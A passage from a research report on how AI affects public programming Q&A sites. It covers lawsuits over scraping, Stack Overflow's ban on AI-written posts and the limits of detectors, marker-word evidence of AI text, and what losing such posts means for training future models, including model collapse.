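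The simulation's weakest assumption is that people would treat an AI company's questions like any others. Every question in the simulation came from a public post by someone who wanted help. Experts may be less willing to answer a question that a company submits to improve its product, and the simulation can't test this because it counts the views that the original posts received. A view also doesn't guarantee an answer, and the company needs answers to learn anything.

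Perplexity is a doubtful measure too. It measures how unusual a question's wording is, and a model may easily answer a strangely worded question. Fono and colleagues assume that badly written questions are rare because moderators remove them, but their own examples of high perplexity include the titles "Elasticsearch Match Specified" and "GitHub uploaded file output trouble".

The model gives no condition for when cooperation lasts, although the paper's title refers to "sustainable mechanisms". In the model, neither player can leave, and the forum loses nothing by publishing a question. In practice, the forum would continue only while the extra activity was worth the moderators' time, and the company only while public answers were better or cheaper than paying experts in private. The company's competitors could also read the answers for free, which weakens its incentive further, and Fono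 and colleagues acknowledge that they left out rival companies. For everyone else, the proposal still has one advantage over a licensing deal, because both the questions and the answers would be public.

### Reddit against Anthropic

Three American lawsuits test whether a platform can stop others from copying pages that anyone can read. They rely on two legal theories, breach of contract and breaking a digital lock. None has reached a judgment on what the defendants did.

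| Case | Main theory | Position after the latest reported ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Contract | Back in a California state court since March 2026, with the merits undecided |
| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | Digital lock | Main claims survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
| Google v. SerpApi | Digital lock | Dismissed in July and again in November 2026; Google had until 30 November to amend |

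Reddit sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots copied posts for training in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Reddit also alleged unjust enrichment, interference with its contracts with users, unfair competition, and trespass to chattels, which here means burdening Reddit's servers. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright.

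That argument rests on preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights. Judge Trina Thompson applied a two-part test. She agreed that Reddit's content is the kind of work copyright covers, but a state claim survives if it requires an extra element that changes its nature. She found such elements in the broken access rules, the load on the servers and the privacy promises to users. Thompson signed the order on 28 March, and Rijo (2026) covered it in September in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*.

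The order only decides which court hears the case. Thompson relied on Reddit's allegations in writing that Anthropic and Reddit "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement", so this is not a finding against Anthropic, though it reads like one. Anthropic had not yet had to answer those allegations on the merits. Its lawyer called the contract theory "an allegation of a bargain".

Other courts have been less receptive to similar claims. A federal appeals court held that copyright law preempted website owners' state-law claim over how Google displayed their sites on phones, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Best Carpet Values, Inc. v. Google LLC*. A New York judge ruled the same way on an unjust enrichment claim about AI training, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). Reddit's contract claim is probably its strongest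 because it depends on a promise, not just on copying.

A defendant in a copyright case can argue fair use, which permits some copying without permission and has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books. Rijo points out that fair use is not a defence to breach of contract. If Reddit wins, a platform that doesn't own its users' posts could forbid copying that copyright law would allow.

### The lock on Google's search results

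The other two cases involve SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff that sends Google automated searches and sells the results. Google tries to block such searches with a system called SearchGuard. Before Google returns any results, SearchGuard sends the visitor's browser a small program to run. An ordinary browser runs it without the user noticing, but most bots fail this test. Google alleges that SerpApi passes the test once with a request that looks legitimate, then shares the resulting pass with machines around the world to send hundreds of millions of fake searches a day.

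Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law written to stop the piracy of films and software, makes it illegal to circumvent a digital lock on a copyrighted work or to supply the tools for doing so. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act. SerpApi calculated that applying the minimum to Google's own count of searches would bring the total to $7.06 trillion.

Google sued under this law in December 2025, and Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on 20 July 2026. Masnick (2026) quotes her two main reasons. The lock must protect a copyrighted work, and many results pages contain only links and facts. The copyright owner must also have authorised the lock. A page about Babe Ruth, for example, may include a photograph that Google has licensed, but a licence to show it doesn't necessarily mean that its owner asked Google to keep bots away.

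The judge permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary results but let Google try again over licensed material. Google returned on 10 August with four supposed sources of authority: its contract with Reddit, contracts with two unnamed partners, and its own privacy policy. She rejected all four on 9 November. The secrecy of the contracts hurt Google because it was asking her to infer permissions from documents she had not seen. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the case ends permanently if Google missed the 30 November deadline. He also stresses that the judge did not rule SerpApi's scraping lawful.

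Reddit's case concerns the same access control, Google's SearchGuard. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes the alleged events. Reddit licenses its posts to Google, which shows extracts in its search results. SerpApi gets past SearchGuard and copies the extracts. Perplexity, an AI search company, buys access to them and stores them in a database for answering questions. Reddit's complaint (2025) alleges that Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

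Perplexity replied that the law doesn't punish anyone "for merely buying scraped data" (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026)). SerpApi argued that Reddit can't sue over posts it doesn't own. At the end of July, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main claims against both companies go ahead. He held that SearchGuard controls access to online works and that Reddit's injuries are the kind the law was meant to prevent, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). He dismissed some other claims, including one for unfair competition. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Reddit still has to prove them.

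The two judges differ mainly over the Reddit contract. Engelmayer thought it mattered that the contract lists specific forbidden uses, whereas Google had only asserted in its first complaint that it held licences in general. This difference seemed to reconcile the decisions until November, when Gonzalez Rogers also considered the Reddit contract and found it did not show that the posts' owners had authorized SearchGuard. The judges sit in different districts, and neither has to follow the other. Whitford (2026), in *Reddit’s US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, calls Engelmayer's reading broad and says it could help others who sue AI companies.

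Gonzalez Rogers's reading seems closer to the wording of the law. Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts, and most have probably never heard of SearchGuard. Reddit's best reply is that users license their posts to it and rely on it to enforce deletions, which it can't do against a company that copies through Google.

### How the theories could reach a researcher

All three defendants are companies, but neither theory has an exception for copying done for research. A doctoral student who writes a crawler for Reddit would face the contract theory first. Under that theory, the student is liable for accepting the terms and breaking them, even if the crawler puts little load on the site and copyright doesn't protect the text. Someone who never registered can argue that they never agreed to the terms, but that argument is harder to make for anyone with an account. A platform would struggle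 to show much financial harm from a few thousand page requests, so the more realistic threats are a closed account, a lawyer's letter and university administrators worried about the dispute.

The lock theory is narrower but could be much more expensive. Ignoring robots.txt doesn't appear to count as circumvention, as Judge Sidney Stein held in December 2025 in Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI. Disguising a crawler is riskier. Google lost, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted that fake browsers, rotating internet addresses and automated CAPTCHA-solving count as circumvention, Novaknown reports. Forum posts, unlike lists of links, are usually copyrighted. If a court treated each of 10,000 disguised requests as a separate act, the minimum damages would be $2 million.

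PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* notes how much the case matters to anyone who measures what appears on a results page, which includes researchers who audit search engines. Google's official Custom Search API allows at most 10,000 queries a day, no longer accepts new customers and closes on 1 January 2027. Its full search API is open only to approved partners. Researchers can buy results from SerpApi for about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches, but Perplexity is in court over the same kind of purchase. The July ruling offers some protection for studies of ordinary links, at least before that judge. Google's amended complaint left out its AI-generated answers, so for now the suit doesn't threaten people who collect them.

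Masnick, who opposes both lawsuits over SearchGuard, worries that platforms will charge AI companies for access and "the rest of us get locked out along the way". The risk is smaller for Stack Overflow's posts than for Reddit's. Stack Overflow's newer posts are covered by CC BY-SA 4.0, in which the author promises not to forbid anyone from circumventing technical locks to use the work as the licence allows. That would make it hard to argue that the authors had authorised a lock, though it doesn't cancel any separate promise a user makes to Stack Exchange. A researcher who downloads the volunteers' copy from the Internet Archive avoids both problems, because that copy has no lock and doesn't require an agreement with Stack Exchange.

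## Bans on AI-written content and what they do to the record

Someone with a complete copy of a site's posts still needs to know whether a person or an AI model wrote each one. Many sites ban text written by AI models, but a ban does not guarantee that people wrote everything there. Stack Overflow introduced its ban on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### A temporary rule that stayed

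The moderators who happened to be on the site that weekend drew up the ban after consulting the company. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy*, they called it temporary because they didn't think a few people had the right to impose a permanent rule. Users had posted thousands of ChatGPT answers, many of which looked right but were wrong. Finding the mistake often took an expert and a careful reading. Anyone could produce these answers in seconds, so they arrived faster than volunteers could check them.

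Later research supported the moderators. Kabir and colleagues found in 2024 that about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions contained errors. Liu (2026) notes in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* that people who compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted human ones still preferred ChatGPT's about a third of the time, usually for the style.

The ban was still in force in July 2026 and was no longer temporary. It covers everything users post except their profiles, and it forbids them to use AI to reword their own answers. Moderators may sanction someone for using AI even if the posts are otherwise acceptable. This is harsh on careful users, but it lets moderators act without checking every answer for mistakes.

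The company let each of the other sites in the network choose its own rule. Server Fault, a site for system administrators, allows AI text if the user labels it, and so do Physics and Web Applications. Under MathOverflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete AI-written mathematics, but people may use AI to polish their English, and the site strongly encourages them to mention it.

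### The order of May 2023 and the strike

On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-written posts and to stop using detectors, programs that estimate whether an AI wrote a text. It published a shorter and much less strict version the next day, and released the private text in July (Stack Exchange, 2023). Under the private version, moderators could accept only an author's own admission as evidence, which included obvious leftovers such as ChatGPT's remarks about its knowledge cutoff. They had to reject reports based on detectors or intuition.

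In practice, this almost ended enforcement. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a notice on Server Fault's discussion site, told users that AI-written posts were now allowed if they met the site's other standards.

The company had tested two detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly flagged 32% of the posts. Counting only posts that several detectors flagged reduced the error to about 12%, which the company still considered too high. It also found that users in Pakistan were suspended for AI use 3.6 times as often as their share of activity would predict, and users in the United States 0.6 times as often. The company blamed the detectors, citing research in which they misclassified 45% to 80% of texts by non-native English speakers. One commenter objected that ChatGPT might be more popular in some countries. This can't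 be settled from the suspension figures, because nobody knows how many of the suspended users had used AI.

Stack Overflow's moderators also objected that they had known since about the second week that detectors were unreliable, and had hardly relied on them. The company had measured the detectors' mistakes but had not checked how often the moderators were wrong.

The moderators began organizing on a private Discord server on 1 June and launched a public petition four days later. They described the strike as a "last resort" to keep bots from overrunning the network, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* draws on 2,070 messages and 14 interviews to explain why a rule about detectors caused such a reaction. Contributors were used to helping run the sites, but the company had been making decisions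 without them for years. The order, whose private version differed from the public one, looked like another of those decisions.

In early August the two sides agreed that moderators could delete a post on the basis of one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. Moderators would warn users before suspending them. The company promised not to order moderators to act against users without a public policy. It also promised to show a warning when someone pastes text into the answer box, because many suspended users hadn't known about the ban. The list of signs is secret so that people can't use it to avoid detection.

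### Wikipedia, Rust and Zig

English-language Wikipedia's guideline of 24 November 2025 only told editors not to generate new articles from scratch with AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a broader ban after reports about AI text had begun to overwhelm them (404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age. German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February by a majority of almost two-thirds (heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

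Wikipedia's guideline on large language models prohibits using them to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still ask AI for suggestions on their own writing if they check each one and the AI adds no content of its own. Separate guidance covers translation. An editor's writing style alone doesn't justify sanctions, because some people write like language models.

Open-source software projects have a similar problem with code. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) explains new rules for the Rust programming language's main repository, which had 1,281 proposed changes waiting for review in August. A polished, well-tested proposal used to show that someone had put in effort, understood the code and might stay to help, but it no longer does. Reviewers also complained about people who pasted reviewers' comments into an AI and posted its reply.

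Rust didn't ban AI completely because it makes decisions by consensus, and its members disagree about AI. Zig, another programming language, bans all AI-written code and prose. The Linux project, by contrast, treats AI as one more tool. Nelson also lists uses that had helped the Rust project, such as translating messages for people who prefer to draft in their own language. Stack Overflow's ban on rewording appears to rule out some of these uses.

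### Why detection is the weak link

Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts, and AI wrote 500 of them. A detector catches 90% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 human ones. It flags 450 AI posts and 475 human posts, so 51% of the flagged posts are human. This happens despite the low error rate because human posts outnumber AI posts 19 to 1.

If *p* is the share of posts that an AI wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, then the human share of flagged posts is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]. The company confused *f* with this share in its order of May 2023. It calculated that either of two detectors would have an error rate of about 50%, then concluded that half of the flagged posts could be human. If the detectors flagged half of all human posts and AI posts were rare, nearly all the flagged posts would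 be human.

The company published better figures in June 2023. *GPT on the platform*, by Philippe Beaudette, reports a test of a Hugging Face detector on 500 answers from before ChatGPT. At the middle setting, the detector wrongly flagged 18% of them. The company wanted no more than 2%, and reached that only at an extreme setting where the sample was too small to be reliable. Beaudette also estimated that AI had written about 2.5% of Stack Overflow's answers in early 2023. The table combines these figures, assuming that the detector always catches 90% of AI posts.

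| AI share of posts | Human posts wrongly flagged | AI posts flagged per 10,000 | Human posts flagged per 10,000 | Human share of flagged posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 225 | 488 | 68% |
| 2.5% | 18% | 225 | 1,755 | 89% |
| 2.5% | 2% | 225 | 195 | 46% |

Even if a detector met the company's standard, almost half of the texts it flagged would be human-written. The true share could be higher, because a setting strict enough to avoid flagging human authors also misses more AI text, and the company didn't report how much.

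Beaudette suspected that moderators were making many mistakes too. Among people who posted at least three answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks had risen from 0.4% to 6.6%. If each suspended user had posted three AI answers, there should have been at least 330 AI answers a week, but the company estimated fewer than 100. Its estimate relied on the drafts the site saves automatically while someone types, since a person who pastes in a finished answer leaves few. Someone who pasted an AI answer and then spent ten minutes reworking it would look like a human author, so the real number may have been higher. The gap is a reason to suspect wrongful suspensions but doesn't prove them, and Beaudette admitted that the company couldn't identify individual mistakes.

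False accusations are unfair to the accused, and they can also distort the record. In the first row of the table, deleting every flagged post would reduce the AI share from 5% to about 0.6%, but it would also delete 475 human posts. If non-native English speakers wrote most of them, the remaining posts would be a biased sample of how programmers write. Researchers can't correct for this bias if they don't know which signs moderators used.

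Human judgement may identify AI-written text better than software does. Wikipedia's volunteers recommend looking for several signs together, and The Decoder reports that they consider detectors better than guessing but no substitute for a person's judgement. Neither people nor detectors are much good at recognizing AI text that someone has edited to sound like their own writing. Because obvious cases are the easiest to remove, the AI text that survives a ban is probably the hardest to recognize.

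### Liu's marker words

Fengming Liu, of the University of Chicago, looked for traces of AI in the posts that remained on Stack Exchange. The study covers 3.8 million answers posted on 170 sites between January 2019 and March 2024. It leaves out Stack Overflow, which would have dominated the results, so it can't show how much AI text got past the network's best-known ban.

Liu used a list of 56 words that earlier studies, mostly of scientific writing, had found language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". Liu chose the list before reading any of the posts, so no word was included because it had become more common on these sites. Liu removed the code from each answer, calculated the share of answers containing each word, averaged these shares, and compared the average with its trend from 2019 to 2022. From the second quarter of 2023, the average was about 14% above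 that trend. Other ways of calculating the trend gave figures of 10% to 21%.

Any group of words can become more common by chance or because people discuss new subjects. To check for this, Liu made 1,000 control lists, replacing each marker word with a random word that had been about as common. The largest increase among these lists was about 7%, half that of the marker list. Without "ensure", the most frequent marker, the marker list still rose 10%. "Delve" did not become more common, though people often associate it with ChatGPT.

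A general shift towards formal writing is a less likely explanation, though Liu couldn't rule it out completely. Use of the words on two lists of other formal words ended slightly below their trends when every site was given equal weight. But when sites with more answers were given more weight, use of connecting words such as "however", which made up one of the lists, rose by up to 10%.

The share of AI-written answers needed to produce a 14% rise in these words depends on how much more often AI uses them than people do. If AI answers contained them five times as often as human answers, the share would be 3.5%. If they contained them twice as often, it would be 14%. Some people may also have picked up the words from reading AI text.

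The rise varied widely between sites. Liu tested 15 site characteristics and found that the best predictor was how often, before ChatGPT's release, someone edited the text of an answer within 30 days of posting. Compared with the control words, the markers rose about 29% on the least edited third of sites and 8% on the middle third, and didn't change on the most edited third. The largest increases were on small sites about particular products, such as the shopping software Magento. The markers didn't increase on Role-playing Games and Skeptics, where users edit more than half of all answers.

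The pattern doesn't seem to come from editors removing AI text or scaring off the people who posted it. It also appeared among answers that nobody had edited, and it depended on how often authors revised their own answers. Once Liu accounted for this, editing by other people explained little more. Perhaps people who keep improving their answers have less use for AI, or AI is more helpful on small product-support sites. Liu hadn't planned to study editing, so it could have been the strongest predictor by chance, but it was also the strongest in 97% of 500 tests on random halves of the sites.

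In Liu's study, neither the 29% rise nor the lack of a rise elsewhere shows what effect the bans had. Many sites announced rules within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but Liu had no record of which sites did or when, and no group of sites known to have had no ban to compare them with.

*Unraveling the Impact* tries to measure the effect of Stack Overflow's ban by comparing the site with AskProgramming, a programming community on Reddit. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers were longer, used more complex language and received more upvotes, but people posted less and fewer newcomers contributed. The researchers attribute the change in the answers to people working harder to show their knowledge, and an experiment with 440 participants supported this.

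The comparison has a serious problem because the ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release. Burtch and colleagues' results for the two sites suggest that a gap would have appeared even without a ban. Undeclared AI answers could also explain some of the extra length, since ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer than human ones. The researchers repeated the analysis using Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which makes the findings about writing style more believable. The fall in posts is much weaker evidence against Stack Overflow's rule than those findings are.

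### Banned sites as a human baseline

Researchers use text from sites that ban AI-written content as a stand-in for human writing, as Han and colleagues did in their study of how programmers' questions became harder. If AI helped write some of the later questions, part of the change they measured could reflect how AI writes rather than what people needed to know.

The problem is worse for anyone testing a detector. If a researcher treats every post from a site with a ban as human-written, but AI wrote 2.5% of them, a perfect detector would flag those posts and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. It would then fail the company's 2% standard, while a worse detector that missed all the AI-written posts could pass.

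Posts from before ChatGPT are safer if nobody has rewritten them since. Liu found that only 1.7% of the edited answers from 2021 and 2022 received their first edit after November 2022, and the edit history shows such changes. But researchers need recent human text to study how people write now or what they ask about newer software.

Open labelling would help more than a ban. Server Fault suggests that users name the AI service, give part of the prompt and quote the output. A researcher could then remove the labelled passages or study them separately. On Stack Overflow, labelling an answer as AI-written can get its author suspended, so people who use AI anyway have a good reason to hide it. Some AI text would still go unlabelled, since an author who wants credit for an answer may leave the label off. But incomplete labels would still give researchers some known AI text from the same site,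 which they could use to test detectors.

Bans also have advantages. They probably deter a fair number of people who follow rules, so more of the remaining text is written by humans. They save volunteers from reading long answers that the people posting them never checked, and a reader who wants an AI's opinion can ask for one elsewhere. MathOverflow's policy still lists AI's inability to answer the site's questions consistently as a reason for its rule. That argument gets weaker as models improve, but some people will still want to hear from another mathematician.

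Bans do the most harm to people who have something useful to contribute but need help writing it. Smith (2026), in *Reddit’s r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*, warns that new restrictions in Reddit's largest open-source community could exclude legitimate developers, and argues for enforcing quality and accountability instead. That is reasonable for code that reviewers can test, but it doesn't solve the original problem on Stack Overflow, where volunteers had no time to check quality.

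A ban is therefore easier to defend as a way to reduce volunteers' workload than as a guarantee that people wrote the posts. For researchers, MathOverflow's rule seems better than Stack Overflow's because it excludes AI-generated mathematics without giving people a reason to hide that AI helped with their English. It would be better still if it required them to disclose that help.

### The platforms' own AI text

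Stack Overflow bans users from posting AI text, but the company has added AI to the site. AI Assist, which moved to the home page in December 2025, answers visitors' questions with quotations from existing posts and uses a language model to fill the gaps. Some users called this hypocritical. Others replied that the ban covers what people post, and AI Assist's replies don't become posts. That distinction is fair, and because the replies aren't posts, they stay out of the data dump. However, AI Assist can still divert questions from the public site.

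Stack Exchange's Answer Assistant put AI text into the public record. Its drafts stayed hidden until users with a reputation of at least 50 had checked and edited them, and the site then published them under a bot's name. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* lists the three trial sites as Arts and Crafts, Raspberry Pi and User Experience. The response from users was largely negative. Even so, readers could see from the bot's name where the text came from, which they can't do when someone posts an AI answer as their own.

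In June 2026 the company went further with a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents exchange solutions to programming problems. An agent first searches for an existing solution. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post, which it is instructed to show to the person in charge before publishing. Other agents and developers who try the solution report what worked and what they had to change. These reports, rather than new posts, earn reputation, and each agent belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account (Stack Overflow, 2026).

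Agents can post unsolved questions, notes on a particular fix ("today I learned") and reusable designs, which the company calls blueprints, on Stack Overflow's platform for AI agents (InfoQ, 2026). The company says it built the platform because agents keep solving the same problems separately and lose the solutions when their sessions end. Mozilla.ai has a similar project with the same purpose, described in *cq* (2026). Stack Overflow's users were not persuaded, and the announcement's score was minus 48 when Velosa wrote about it in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (2026).

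Testing solutions in real projects should catch many of the plausible mistakes that led to the 2022 ban. It may be worse at catching mistakes that many agents share. A dozen agents could report that the byte-count function works without trying a number that exposes its bug. Agents that run on the same model are likely to overlook the same things, so their reports are weaker evidence than the same number from unrelated people.

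For researchers, a separate site for agents at least makes clear which posts are AI-written, provided that people don't copy them back to Stack Overflow. Its record of AI models' mistakes could be valuable to people who study the models. In the launch post, the company recommends this material to AI labs for training and evaluating their models, but it doesn't mention a public data dump.

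## What future models lose and what replaces it

Language models learned to program partly from public answers. InCoder, an early public code model, was trained on 159 GB of openly licensed code and 57 GB of Stack Overflow questions, answers and comments, according to *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023). Han and colleagues note that Meta's first LLaMA model also used Stack Exchange posts. Anyone with an old data dump still has those posts, so the worry is software that appeared or changed after people stopped asking in public. A model can be trained on a new library's manual, but there will be few posts in which one person describes a strange error and another explains it.

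This will hold models back only if such posts teach something that manuals and code don't, and if developers can't get it elsewhere.

### How much the answers are worth

The direct test is to train the same model with and without the posts. Stack Overflow publishes results of this kind on the page where it sells its data. Fine-tuning (further training) on its posts raised the share of "perfect" answers from 14% to 32% for the model MPT 30B and from 37% to 55% for Code Llama 34B. These are the seller's figures, and some of the 1,000 test questions came from its own Stack Exchange sites. A model trained on a site's posts should do better on that site's questions, if only because it has learned what a good answer there looks like.

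The company also cites a result from the InCoder paper. A small version of the model solved 9% of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, when its training data included Stack Overflow, and 5% when it didn't. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, it scored 9.8% with Stack Overflow and 6.1% without. But the version trained on Stack Overflow also saw more than twice as much text, 25 billion tokens against 11 billion, so part of the gain may come from more training.

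Marin, a project that builds open models and publishes its experiments, found less benefit from Stack Exchange text. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists a trial that added the text in the last stage of training, when developers usually bring in their best data, and found "no major improvement". Trials with Wikipedia and scientific papers had the same result, so this kind of trial may be a weak test of any source.

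Training repeatedly on old posts from an archive that has stopped growing is a poor replacement for training on new ones. *High Quality Many Epochs vs. Lower quality fewer epoch*, another Marin experiment, describes training runs of 42 billion tokens. One Stack Exchange collection had about 20 billion tokens, so training went through it roughly twice. A smaller selection had 1.26 billion, which meant about 33 passes. The team concluded that more text of lower quality was better on all its measures than repeating a little good text. Those measures cover general web text and exam questions, not code, and nobody needs to go through the archive 33 times.

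*MixtureVitae* (2025) suggests that the form of training material matters more than its source. Its researchers trained models on 100 billion tokens of an open corpus, leaving out one part at a time. Removing web pages hardly changed coding scores. Removing the instruction data, which consists largely of problems with worked answers, cut the score on school mathematics problems from 0.47 to 0.03 and sharply lowered the score on the coding benchmark MBPP. Question-and-answer sites are a natural source of worked problems, but there are others.

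None of these experiments used a model close to today's best. They make it plausible that the posts helped earlier models, but they don't show how much worse a large current model would perform without them.

### Software that keeps changing

Tests on changing software come closer to the worry. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three popular Python libraries. It separated functions that stayed the same throughout from those that developers had added, removed or changed. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name functions from a description, and recall the exact inputs a function takes in a given version.

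GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on the stable functions and 86.1 on the changing ones. The gap was usually widest for the newest releases. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1 scored 7.5 points lower on changing functions than on stable ones in the oldest release, and 24.8 points lower in the newest. Letting the model reason first narrowed the gap in the newest release only to 21.7 points. Larger size didn't help either. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, trained on the same corpus, declined almost in parallel, though the largest scored highest throughout.

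Cipollone and colleagues conclude that this pattern depends more on how much code used each version at training time than on whether the version came out before the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show the same pattern, even though their cutoffs are later than every release in the test. The conclusion is an inference, because they didn't vary the amount of code directly, but it fits the steady scores on stable functions from the same releases.

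The result supports the idea that models are weaker where people have written little. It doesn't show that missing Stack Overflow answers are the reason, because Cipollone and colleagues describe a shortage of code, and programmers can publish plenty of code without asking questions. However, when a model doesn't know that a function has changed, it tends to use familiar functions that still work. If AI writes much of the new public code, examples of new functions may build up more slowly than they used to.

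*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites two earlier tests that found similar weaknesses. In one, GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of 116 version-specific Python problems, even with ten attempts at each. In the other, accuracy fell for recent versions with little training material.

A test on Stack Overflow questions is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score fell from 6.59 on questions posted before its cutoff to 5.44 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97. The researchers attribute the drops to memorization, since the models had probably seen the older answers. But questions on the site were also getting harder around the time of the cutoffs, in April and June 2024, and harder questions would lower the scores too.

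### Model collapse

As people post less, AI-written text may become a larger share of public text, and developers may end up training models on the output of earlier ones. Doing this repeatedly can make models worse, a decline known as model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with introducing the concept.

The simplest case, which needs no language model, starts with *n* random values from a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each round consists of fitting a new curve to the values by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those values most probable, then discarding them and drawing *n* new ones from the fitted curve for the next round.

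The fitted variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. That mean always lies at least as close to the values, by this measure, as the true mean does, so the estimate comes out slightly too small. On average it is 1 − 1/*n* times the variance of the curve that produced the values. After *k* rounds the expected variance is therefore

σ<sub>k</sub>² = σ<sub>0</sub>² (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>k</sup>

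With *n* = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance on average, and about 60% is left after 50 rounds. Values far from the middle become rare and then practically disappear. In a corpus of programming text, those values would be obscure languages and unusual errors. Larger samples slow the loss, and with *n* = 10,000 more than 99% of the variance would survive 50 rounds. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the average loss, but in a typical run the spread still shrinks towards zero because the random errors multiply.

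Most of the damage comes from discarding the old values. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Kazdan and colleagues (2025) on how outcomes can differ when developers add new data to the old instead of replacing it. In the bell-curve example, suppose each round adds 100 values to the pool and fits the curve to all of them. By round *t*, the new values make up only 1/*t* of the pool, so they move its mean much less. The expected loss in that round falls from 1/*n* to 1/(*nt*²), which soon becomes negligible.

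| Rounds | Variance left if new values replace the old | Variance left if new values join the old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 98.4% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 98.4% |

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error in real models besides small samples: a model may be unable to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best fit. More samples alone don't fix either problem. *Screening Collapse* cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, some researchers found that errors level off when data accumulate, while others argue that accumulation only delays collapse.

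It is also unclear how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), using an analysis based on normal distributions, argues that even 1% changes the outcome. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies the type of model behind many image generators, the output kept drifting even when 10% of each round's training data was fresh. These results are compatible because a little real data may prevent total collapse and still leave a large error. Neither paper gives a safe percentage for programming text, but *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence that code models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output.

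Developers can keep the dumps from before ChatGPT indefinitely, and these hold millions of human posts. Selecting new human posts is harder. Liu followed 9,573 regular Stack Exchange authors who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found some evidence that words typical of AI became more common in their answers on code-heavy sites. Taking text only from established members would therefore not guarantee that a human wrote it.

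Model collapse seems less concerning than the lack of new public material. A developer who keeps every post from 2022 can prevent a model from losing what those posts contain, but none of them explains a library released in 2026.

### Training without sites that opted out

Crawler blocking also takes text away from developers who respect it. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They took FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages, and removed pages from sites whose robots.txt files excluded AI crawlers in January 2025, which eliminated 8% of the tokens. Then they trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 100 billion training tokens.

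Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8, and the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5. The small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, where the two models scored 57.5 and 52.2. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so guessing gives 50. Without that test, the model trained on the full collection leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Differences this small are probably noise, which suggests that opt-outs made no measurable difference to general knowledge.

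Fan and colleagues then also removed 1,158 news publishers, and the average barely changed, to 42.6. They think other sites had republished enough of the news to make up for the loss. The model trained without opted-out pages did worse, however, on facts from tables and lists and on false statements that people had written to mislead models.

Among specialised fields, the researchers found a gap in medicine. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that had opted out. The medical pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a run with far less training, the PubMedQA score didn't improve. Adding back news pages, or mathematics and science pages, made no clear difference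 in those fields.

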